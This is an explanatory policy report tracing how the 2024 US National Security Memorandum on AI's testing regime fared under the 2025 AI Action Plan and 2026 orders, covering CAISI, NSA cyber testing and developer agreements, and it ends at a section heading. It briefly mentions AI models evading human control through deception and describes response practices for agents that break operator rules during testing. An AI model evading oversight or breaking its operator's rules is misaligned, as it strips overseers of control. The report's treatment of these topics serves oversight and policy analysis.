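# How much of the 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI survived in the 2025 AI Action Plan

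## The two documents and the change of administration between them

On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on artificial intelligence (AI), known as NSM-25. Part of it told several federal agencies to set up tests of whether the most capable AI models might help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Nine months later the administration of his successor, Donald Trump, published *America's AI Action Plan* (the Plan). The policies it recommended were mostly about faster AI development, data centers and exports, but they also included testing for much the same dangers. In June 2026 Trump rescinded NSM-25 and issued a new memorandum.

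The apparatus that Biden ordered was made up of offices, tests, working arrangements with companies and duties to report. Which of those parts survived the change of administration, in what form, and with what force behind them? Each part needs its own answer, because in 2025 Trump's officials neither adopted the memorandum nor threw it out. The main dates are these:

- 30 October 2023: Biden signed a broad executive order on AI, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), and in it called for the memorandum.
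- 24 October 2024: Biden issued the memorandum.
- 20 January 2025: Trump took office and revoked the executive order, but not the memorandum, in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025).
- June 2025: the Department of Commerce renamed the office that tests AI models.
- 23 July 2025: the White House published the Plan.
- June 2026: Trump signed an order on voluntary assessment of AI models' cyber abilities on 2 June and replaced the memorandum on 5 June, a sequence that Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) recounts.

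### Orders, memoranda and plans

An American president can instruct the executive branch through several kinds of document. The best known is the executive order, which typically tells officials how to run their agencies or carry out the law. Presidents must publish executive orders in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. National security directives are a separate series, and many are secret. The Congressional Research Service, in *Presidential Directives* (2019), notes that their name changes with the president: George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama Presidential Policy Directives, and Trump National Security Presidential Memoranda. Biden's were called National Security Memoranda.

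The main practical difference between an executive order and a directive is that a directive can be kept secret. Harold Relyea, a longtime specialist at the same research service, explained in the Federation of American Scientists' *What's the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (2013) that an executive order, unlike a directive, must almost always be published to take legal effect. Biden published only part of his memorandum. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy texts, contains that part. A classified annex covers other matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI, so nobody outside government can compare the whole memorandum with what came after it.

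In other respects the two forms carry similar weight. The distinction seems "more a matter of form than of substance", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014), since a president can use either to direct officials and agencies. A directive of either kind that has continuing effect stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a later president amends, repeals or replaces it.

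Unlike the memorandum, the Plan is advisory. Trump had ordered his advisers to write it, and three of them signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios for science and technology, David Sacks for AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio for national security. Their stated objective, in the copy on Chiang's personal website, was to "articulate policy recommendations". The R Street Institute, in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, counts more than 90 policy goals. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, calls them nonbinding. An agency that didn't follow one of the recommendations would be ignoring White House advice, which can have consequences, but it would not be breaching a presidential order unless Trump had issued one on the same point.

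### Why Biden issued the memorandum

Biden's executive order of 2023 covered consumer protection, jobs, civil rights and much else. Its fourth section concerned safety and security, and there he singled out what he called dual-use foundation models. These are models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

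- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, in support of powerful cyberattacks;
- evading human control through deception.

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Trump's officials later wrote CBRNE, with a final E for explosives.

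In the order, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing these models to report on their training, on how they protected the finished model from theft, and on the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave). Until the Secretary set better criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold reflects a particular concern about biology, which also appears in the order's instructions on CBRN threats. Biden separately told the Department of Energy to develop tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical dangers, among others.

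The memorandum came out of section 4.8 of this order, in which Biden gave two of his senior advisers 270 days to draft it. It was to guide the military and the intelligence agencies in adopting AI, with practices to protect people's rights and safety, and to direct action against hostile foreign uses of AI. Neither instruction covers the testing of private companies' models, which came from elsewhere in the order. Biden described the memorandum's testing tasks as "consistent with broader taskings on AI safety", referring to the order's fourth section. The testing work was therefore based on both the order and the memorandum, and Trump revoked the order more than sixteen months before he revoked the memorandum.

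Biden's memorandum set three objectives for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to use powerful AI, with safeguards, for national security; and to build a stable and responsible framework for governing AI internationally. Biden's officials had narrowed their attention since the executive order, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. They mostly left aside older, specialized systems such as face recognition and concentrated on frontier models. The memorandum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI system "near the cutting-edge of performance", as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments. Because the definition is relative to other models, a frontier model of 2024 may no longer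 be one in 2026.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that testing AI systems for danger would help the military adopt them faster, because officials who are unsure whether a system is safe and reliable will be slow to try it. CSIS added that staff who know which uses are forbidden need not fear unknowingly breaking a rule. Trump took nearly the opposite view of his predecessors' rules when he replaced the memorandum. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". His complaint was about how the government buys and uses AI, which is a separate matter from testing whether a company's model could help build a weapon.

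### How section 3.3 divided the testing

Most of the memorandum's instructions on dangerous AI capabilities are in section 3.3, which covers managing risks to AI safety, security and trustworthiness. Biden began from the view that current and near-future systems could cause harm through deliberate misuse or accidents, and that the government needed a standing ability to test for this. He divided the work by type of danger and level of secrecy.

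| Danger | Agencies responsible | Kind of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, models acting on their own | Commerce, through its AI Safety Institute | Unclassified, before and after release |
| Cyberattack | National Security Agency, with the institute | Classified |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, with the institute and the National Security Agency | Classified and unclassified |
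| Biological and chemical weapons | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute, in consultation with Defense | Classified, starting with a roadmap and a pilot project |

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) was an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Biden made it the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing. Much of its job was testing models before their developers released them, known as pre-deployment testing. These tests are valuable largely because a developer who learns of a dangerous ability at this stage can still add safeguards or delay the release. Biden told the institute to share its results and any suitable remedies with the developer before release.

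Classified testing uses secret threat information or weapons data and takes place in secure facilities with cleared staff. To judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapon design is correct, and therefore dangerous, a tester has to know the correct answer, and the law keeps much of that knowledge secret. Biden therefore excluded nuclear risk from Commerce's unclassified work and gave the lead to the Department of Energy, whose nuclear security arm is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Chemical and biological expertise is spread more widely across government, and he gave no single agency the lead for classified tests in those fields.

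Agencies that tested AI systems for safety had to share their results with the institute, subject to the rules on classified information. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer and pass on recommendations. The institute had to report its findings to the president, as did the Department of Energy for nuclear and radiological risks. Most of the tasks had deadlines of 120 to 540 days.

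Testing under Section 3.3 required the companies' consent in both the classified and unclassified programs. Biden left it to the agencies considering an AI system, rather than the institute, to judge whether it was good enough for the government's own national security use. Besides mass harm, he asked that unclassified tests address, where appropriate, risks to civil rights such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Other paragraphs dealt with AI safety research, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and the publication of biological models and data.

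### What Trump revoked in January 2025

On his first day in office, Trump revoked a list of 78 actions, including Executive Order 14110. The AI memorandum was not on the list, but Trump told his national security adviser to review every National Security Memorandum issued under Biden and to recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind.

Three days later he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), in which he called for the action plan and opened another review. Officials were to review everything done under the revoked order and identify anything that might obstruct the new policy goal of American "global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind their conflicting actions. The review probably covered the memorandum too, since Biden had declared in the memorandum's opening that it fulfilled section 4.8 of the revoked order. But Trump had named national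 security as one of the purposes of AI dominance, alongside human flourishing and economic competitiveness, so an official who wanted to keep testing models for weapons-related abilities could argue that the work served the new policy.

The revocation of the executive order removed Biden's instruction to make companies report on their most powerful models. The memorandum remained in force, and for more than a year it referred agencies to the revoked order for the definitions of some terms, including "dual-use foundation model."

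### The Plan's passage on frontier models

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio arranged the Plan in three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces all three. The passage on dangerous abilities is in the third pillar, after several pages on export controls and directly before the passage on biosecurity. It opens with the premise that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks in areas such as cyberattacks and the development of CBRNE weapons, which would have fitted into Biden's memorandum.

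The reason for testing is less familiar. American companies lead in AI, the argument runs, so the dangers in their models are "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". By examining an American model today, the government learns what it may have to defend against once foreign developers catch up. Four recommended actions follow:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Commerce had renamed the AI Safety Institute, should lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies expert in cyber and CBRNE risks.
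- CAISI and the national security agencies should look for vulnerabilities and hostile foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy, including backdoors (hidden means of access or control). They should also compare American and foreign abilities and track the adoption of foreign AI.
- Federal agencies should give priority to recruiting leading AI researchers.
- CAISI, the national security agencies and research institutions should together build national security evaluations and keep them up to date.

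The two administrations held similar views of the dangers. Both named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and both gave the lead role to the same Commerce Department office. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the Plan, said that giving the government the staff, expertise and authority to guard against such risks should be a "bipartisan priority".

The reasons for testing changed more than the list of dangers did. Biden put his testing instructions in a part of the memorandum about American AI development, and he wanted developers to hear about problems in time to fix them. The AI Action Plan argues that the risks in American models are likely a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This gives the government a reason to learn what a model can do, but less reason to get the model changed. The argument also depends on the American lead.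 If foreign developers are close behind, the warning is short, and if one of them moves ahead in some field, tests of American models may give no warning there. Trump's advisers also had more than foreign governments in mind. They called an understanding of these risks vital for homeland security as well as national defense, and in the biosecurity passage they worried about "malicious actors" in general.

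The four actions are also much less specific than section 3.3. They do not mention testing before release, classified tests, or remedies a developer might apply. The National Security Agency and the National Nuclear Security Administration are not named, though both plainly belong among the agencies with relevant expertise. A separate passage on evaluations, in the innovation pillar, mainly covers the reliability and performance of AI systems and how agencies can test systems for their own purposes.

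The Plan did not repeal the memorandum, so the memorandum's more detailed instructions still stood. Both documents remained in place for more than ten months, until Trump issued NSPM-11. An agency that kept testing frontier models during that time could cite an order from Biden, a recommendation from Trump's advisers, or both.

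## The office that tests models with their developers

Both presidents gave the lead in testing to an office with no regulatory power. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an AI safety summit in Britain, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page. She told an interviewer at CSIS that the institute focused on advanced AI, particularly frontier models.

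Its work still depends on companies' consent, although Trump's officials have since renamed the office twice and replaced its leaders several times.

### From AISI to CAISI

In the memorandum, Biden called Commerce the "primary United States Government point of contact with private sector AI developers", as quoted by the Center for Health Security (2024). He described the institute's work as "voluntary pre- and post-public deployment testing", as quoted in Mondaq's *The Biden Administration Issues National Security Memorandum on AI*.

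Biden also gave the institute 180 days to issue guidance for developers on testing dual-use foundation models and managing their risks, according to JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*. Other agencies had to send the institute the results of a safety test within 30 days of finishing it.

Some lawyers expected parts of this to outlast Biden. The law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) pointed to AI measures from Trump's first term and suggested that the two administrations' policies might have something in common. By May 2025 Trump's officials were planning to rename the office the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety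 and Leadership* (2025).

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would drop "safety" from its name and become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The accompanying list of duties is much closer to Biden's than this complaint suggests.

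| Function | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Lutnick's directive, June 2025 | The Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with companies | Government's primary contact for private AI developers | Government's primary contact for industry | Partner of frontier developers in evaluations |
| Testing | Voluntary and unclassified, before and after release | Voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations; timing unstated | Evaluations for national security risks; timing unstated |
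| Results | Shared with the developer before release, with suitable remedies | Unstated | Unstated |
| Work with other agencies | Agencies send in their own test results | Joint methods and evaluations with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, among others | Joint evaluations with agencies expert in cyber and CBRNE risks |
| Adversaries' AI systems | Not among the institute's testing tasks | Evaluations of abilities, security flaws and foreign influence | Much the same as in the directive |

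The office's role as contact point carried over almost word for word. Lutnick also kept the limits on its testing, which remained voluntary and left the classified work to others. He told the office to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", three fields that Biden had also assigned to it.

Biden instructed the office to test models before release and to give developers remedies in time to use them. Lutnick's list of duties includes neither instruction. Under that list, the office could still do everything Biden had asked, but it could also test only models already on the market. In practice, CAISI kept seeking early access to models, and its May 2026 agreements explicitly provide for it.

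Lutnick also gave the office new duties, including examining AI systems made by adversaries and representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The former safety institute thus took on a role in trade diplomacy, which gave it an interest in the success of the companies whose models it tests. Biden had also wanted American companies to lead, but he had not asked the institute to defend them against foreign regulators.

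The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). This is a fair description of the testing, but it omits the new duties.

Lutnick issued his directive seven weeks before the White House published the Plan. The Plan's recommendations on adversaries' systems follow his wording closely, including the concern about backdoors. Trump's advisers were therefore mostly endorsing a decision that a cabinet member had already made about this office. The Plan still mattered because it put the White House publicly behind an office whose future had been uncertain during the new administration's first months.

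### How a voluntary test works

A test starts with an agreement between the office and a developer that lets evaluators examine a model before its public release.

The developer then provides access. Under the most recent agreements, it may supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests. If a tester asks a commercial model how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester learns that the refusal worked, but not whether the model could have answered correctly. That ability matters if someone finds a way around the refusal, or steals the model and removes the safeguards. Testing both versions lets evaluators distinguish the model's abilities from the effects of its safeguards.

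Evaluators then test the model on tasks related to a danger and compare its results with those of other models. CAISI's public reports give an idea of how it measures general ability. A July 2026 chart places models on a scale where a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten (NIST, 2026). If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher would have odds of ten to one, or a chance of about 91 percent. The chart also shows the statistical uncertainty around each estimate.

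This kind of scale is useful for tracking progress and comparing developers, but it does not by itself show at what point a model becomes dangerous. To determine that, evaluators need tasks that resemble the steps of a real attack and someone who knows which steps are hard.

Much of this knowledge lies outside NIST, so other agencies take part. The TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) is an interagency group that the institute, and later CAISI, convened to work on such tests. CAISI contributes its relationships with developers and its skill in measuring AI, while other agencies contribute their knowledge of weapons, intelligence and network defense. Lutnick did not name the taskforce in his directive, but he told CAISI to develop methods and conduct evaluations with the same kinds of agencies.

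The last step is feedback, which the developer can act on or ignore. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026 by the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies is legally required to listen to the office.

Some evidence suggests that CAISI's feedback has had less visible effect than that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. When companies release a new model, they usually publish a document describing its abilities and the tests it went through. Transformer examined these documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, but none from CAISI. The comparison is not conclusive, because a company may leave out findings that a government agency wants to keep confidential.

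A 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models showed that testing may count for little in a decision. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic's models went offline for a time. CAISI appears to have tested the model only days earlier, and its director was reportedly briefed on the model's technical abilities. But Transformer attributed the outcome mainly to a contest for influence among senior officials, business leaders and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. Although Commerce was formally responsible for the decision, its own testing office seems to have had only a marginal role.

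### The agreements and the first joint tests

Anthropic and OpenAI made their agreements with the institute in August 2024, two months before Biden issued the memorandum. The memorandum gave presidential backing to this existing arrangement and added a target. Within 180 days, the institute was to pursue voluntary preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. It was only required to pursue the tests, because developers could decline.

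The institute began this kind of work with help from Britain. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested models from both companies. The test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, according to the EA Crux Project, the first joint evaluation by the two governments. One model from each company would meet the number Biden had asked for, but that alone does not prove that the institute carried out his order, because he also specified the dangers to test for and wanted the developers to have the results before release. The deadline was 22 April 2025, three months into Trump's presidency.

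Trump's officials kept both agreements, but CAISI has said that it renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The changes could be anything from new wording to different rights of access. Both companies were willing to continue under an administration that had revoked Biden's reporting requirement, which suggests that they saw some advantage of their own in the tests.

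On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements provide for "pre-deployment evaluations and other research". They also cover assessment after release. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, said that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI".

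With these agreements, CAISI had arrangements with five of the most important American developers, up from two under Biden. Under Trump, the testing program kept the main elements of Biden's, which were voluntary participation, access before release and further assessment afterwards. Officials now described the purpose as national security testing rather than safety testing, the term used in the memorandum.

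The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, and Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation for removing it. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Hindustan Times' republication of an article by The Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar, cites unnamed sources who said that White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI. Neither report describes the agreements as cancelled, but the episode suggests that CAISI acted before the White House had decided who should be in charge of testing.

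### Money, staff and directors

CAISI is small for the job that both presidents gave it. It started with about $10 million in 2024, and its regular annual funding from Congress is still $10 million. For 2026 it also had a share of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. Transformer puts the total for 2026 at about $15 million.

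How CAISI compares with the British institute depends on which budget figure is used for CAISI. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), counts only CAISI's regular $10 million and puts its budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The disparity is striking because most of the developers whose models need testing are American.

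Transformer reports that CAISI is widely believed to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its staff include Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. But departures can easily weaken a small group of specialists, and the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the office had lost people.

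Several members of Congress want to give it more money and a basis in law:

- In February 2026 four senators from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would write the office into statute. A Senate committee had approved an earlier version in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.
- On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do the same and authorize funding, as described in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).
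- A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million.

The House bill sets CAISI's funding at $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that this sum could let CAISI do somewhat more of its current work, and do it somewhat better. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the office out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it out of Commerce altogether, on the grounds that an office that looks for dangers in successful products may fit awkwardly in a department devoted to economic growth.

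Leadership has been a more immediate problem than money. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director, and the White House removed him within four days. The Washington Post reported that officials acted after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Ramkumar's sources also linked the decision to the administration's feud with the company. If these accounts are right, Burns's removal had little to do with his ability to run the office.

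Fall, who had held senior posts at the Department of Energy in Trump's first term, replaced him and resigned in July. According to a department official cited in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and had already begun to consider candidates for the permanent post, which was still vacant in November. This is a practical weakness for an office that depends on voluntary cooperation, because developers have to negotiate access to their most valuable products with someone who may soon leave.

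### The halt to public reports

In June 2026 the White House reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models while the government implemented Trump's new executive order. That order gave security agencies and the Treasury a prominent role in assessing models' cyber abilities. Ramkumar reported the halt in the week after Trump replaced Biden's memorandum, citing sources who said the instruction came from officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The sources also said CAISI was still evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

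Ramkumar described a dispute within the government over who should do the testing. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had assigned a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's role. Sacks and other advisers worried that overzealous testing by anyone would slow the release of new models. Trump's new national security memorandum may have added to CAISI's difficulties. Its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI, whereas Biden's memorandum had put the same office at the center of the unclassified work.

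The White House neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said that many agencies contributed to Trump's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. The story therefore relied at first on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, about the reported instruction on 26 June. Budd (2026) referred to "reports" of the instruction, so his letter shows concern in Congress but is not independent evidence that the halt took place. He presented publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). This argument appealed to the administration's own goals, since Trump's advisers had built the Plan around winning a technological race.

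If there was a complete ban, it did not last long. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July. Officials may have lifted the ban by then or made an exception for foreign models. An exception would fit the Plan's emphasis on tracking adversaries. A report on a Chinese model that anyone can download also avoids the most sensitive question in the domestic program, which is how much to reveal about an American company's product.

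In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, made a narrower complaint than Budd's. He wrote to Lutnick about CAISI's lack of a permanent leader and its "recent cessation of publishing information on PRC AI models' propaganda and censorship" (Khanna, 2026). The summary in House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) also mentions missing information on content manipulation. Khanna's letter is evidence that CAISI was leaving one kind of finding out of its public work that summer, but it does not establish that the office had stopped publishing entirely.

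The Associated Press reported on 8 November, without attributing the point to anonymous sources, that the office had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not respond to AP's specific questions. Later that month the office's website still listed the July assessment under its news and updates. The evidence best fits an interruption in publishing in June, at least one public report in July, and a second interruption that continued into November. The reason for the second interruption is less clear than for the first, which Ramkumar's sources had tied to the new executive order.

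Developers can still receive their results privately, but the loss leaves researchers and state officials more reliant on what the companies publish about themselves. Members of Congress also have less evidence for deciding whether the office deserves a larger budget. Ramkumar noted that a civilian agency like CAISI had been able to share its findings with the public and other researchers, and that analysts doubted this would continue if security agencies took more control.

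### A third name

In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties nearly identical to those in Lutnick's June 2025 directive, with "SI" in place of "AI". The office remains part of NIST. It still serves as industry's primary point of contact, makes voluntary agreements and leads unclassified evaluations.

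The office's independence is more doubtful. Two former officials told the Associated Press that it had recently grown closer to the White House, and that its leaders had been asked to report informally to one of the president's offices. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to Trump could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money.

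Biden also required the institute to send its findings to the president, but he did so through a published instruction. The institute could then publish its assessments too. An informal arrangement gives outsiders no rule to consult, and as long as the office publishes nothing, they cannot compare its findings with what the administration says about them.

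## Testing for cyberattack ability

Biden assigned unclassified testing of AI models' cyber abilities to the AI Safety Institute and classified testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), a military intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks. Trump's officials have kept both kinds of testing but given the NSA more authority. In an executive order of June 2026, Trump put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models have cyber abilities that call for special handling. The order does not mention CAISI, the institute's successor.

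### Open tests and secret tests

Section 3.3 of the memorandum (White House, 2024) contains the instructions for both offices. The institute's first tests had to check, among other things, whether a model could aid offensive cyber operations, meaning breaking into, spying on or damaging other people's computer systems. Its guidance for developers had to explain how to measure this ability. A commentator in Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) thought the first tests were feasible because the institute was already working with developers, but wondered how they would fit with the guidance due in the same 180 days.

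Biden gave the NSA 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to make its AI Security Center capable of "rapid systematic classified testing" of AI models' capacity to detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats. The tests were meant to measure how much a misused model could speed up an attack.

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, had already created the center to bring together the agency's work on AI security, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*. It was to study threats to AI technology and help provide more secure AI for national security systems and defense manufacturers. This work was mostly about protecting AI systems from attackers, and Biden added the problem of attackers who use AI systems as tools.

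Biden told the NSA's AI Security Center to develop the ability to test AI models for cyberattack capability, but he didn't set a number of models to test, so the center could have met the deadline without testing any commercial ones. There appears to be no public statement of whether it met the deadline, which fell a month into Trump's second term.

Biden did not explain in the memorandum why cyberattack ability needed two sets of tests, but the reasons are fairly clear. In an unclassified test, evaluators can use practice networks, published software flaws and the puzzles that security researchers set for one another. They can measure how far a model gets without human help, how it compares with earlier models, and whether the developer's safeguards stop it. The developer's engineers can see what happened, and other researchers can repeat the test. But evaluators without access to classified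 information can't tell whether a model has found a technique that a hostile intelligence service is already using, or whether its attack would get through a military network's defenses.

The NSA's testers can compare a model's methods with those of foreign governments and judge whether the model would save a capable attacker months of work or only a few hours. They can also test models on software flaws that the manufacturer has not yet fixed. Using such a flaw in a public test would reveal it to every attacker who read the results.

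Keeping the tasks secret also makes it much less likely that a model solves them because the solutions were in its training data. Developers train their models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which may include solutions to published tasks. But secrecy also means that the developer may learn only that its model passed a threshold, and nobody outside the government can check how the testers set it.

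Open tests are therefore better suited to showing how a model helps a beginner, since much is publicly known about what experienced hackers can do, while secret tests can better show what it adds for a foreign intelligence service. Biden told the NSA to coordinate its testing with the institute's.

### Cyber risk in the Plan

The AI Action Plan kept cyberattack on the list of dangers, gave CAISI the lead and left out the NSA. The instruction to the NSA's AI Security Center in Biden's memorandum remained in force, and for most of a year it was the basis for the NSA's part in testing.

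The center has outlasted that memorandum. In October 2026 it worked with CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks, on ten voluntary practices for AI developers. The practices cover what to do when an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, breaks its operator's rules during training or testing. Developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm the agent is contained before letting it resume work, and notify the government. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* gives the center's new name as the Super Intelligence Security Center.

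NIST presented the practices as progress on the Plan's recommendation to include AI incidents in the government's existing procedures for responding to cyber incidents. The project shows that CAISI and the NSA still cooperate on technical work despite their departments' rivalry over who should test models.

### Mythos and the dropped draft

The rivalry became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications on its own. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but shared it with 50 organizations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their software. The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to another 70, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its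 existing users and the government.

Anthropic was describing its own product, but the White House took the claim seriously. The dispute raised the questions of how the government finds out what a new model can do and who gets to use a powerful hacking tool first. Trump later addressed both in his order.

Several options were under discussion. The National Cyber Director's office met technology companies and trade groups in late April. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was considering a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI models used by federal, state and local governments. CAISI announced its three new testing agreements a day after that report. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation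 ahead of guardrails.

By then, intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Officials' plans appeared to favor the intelligence agencies. In Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that intelligence agencies needed early access to models useful for hacking and cyber defense, but that Commerce should also have a role in AI policy.

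Trump abandoned a planned signing of an executive order around 21 May and signed a revised version on 2 June (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The May draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received it, while the signed order allows up to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. Trump also added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult.

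The shorter period was a substantial concession. A company that releases a new model every few months could have had its next one almost ready by the end of a 90-day wait. Adding Commerce was a smaller change, because the department gained the right to give its views but not a leading role.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

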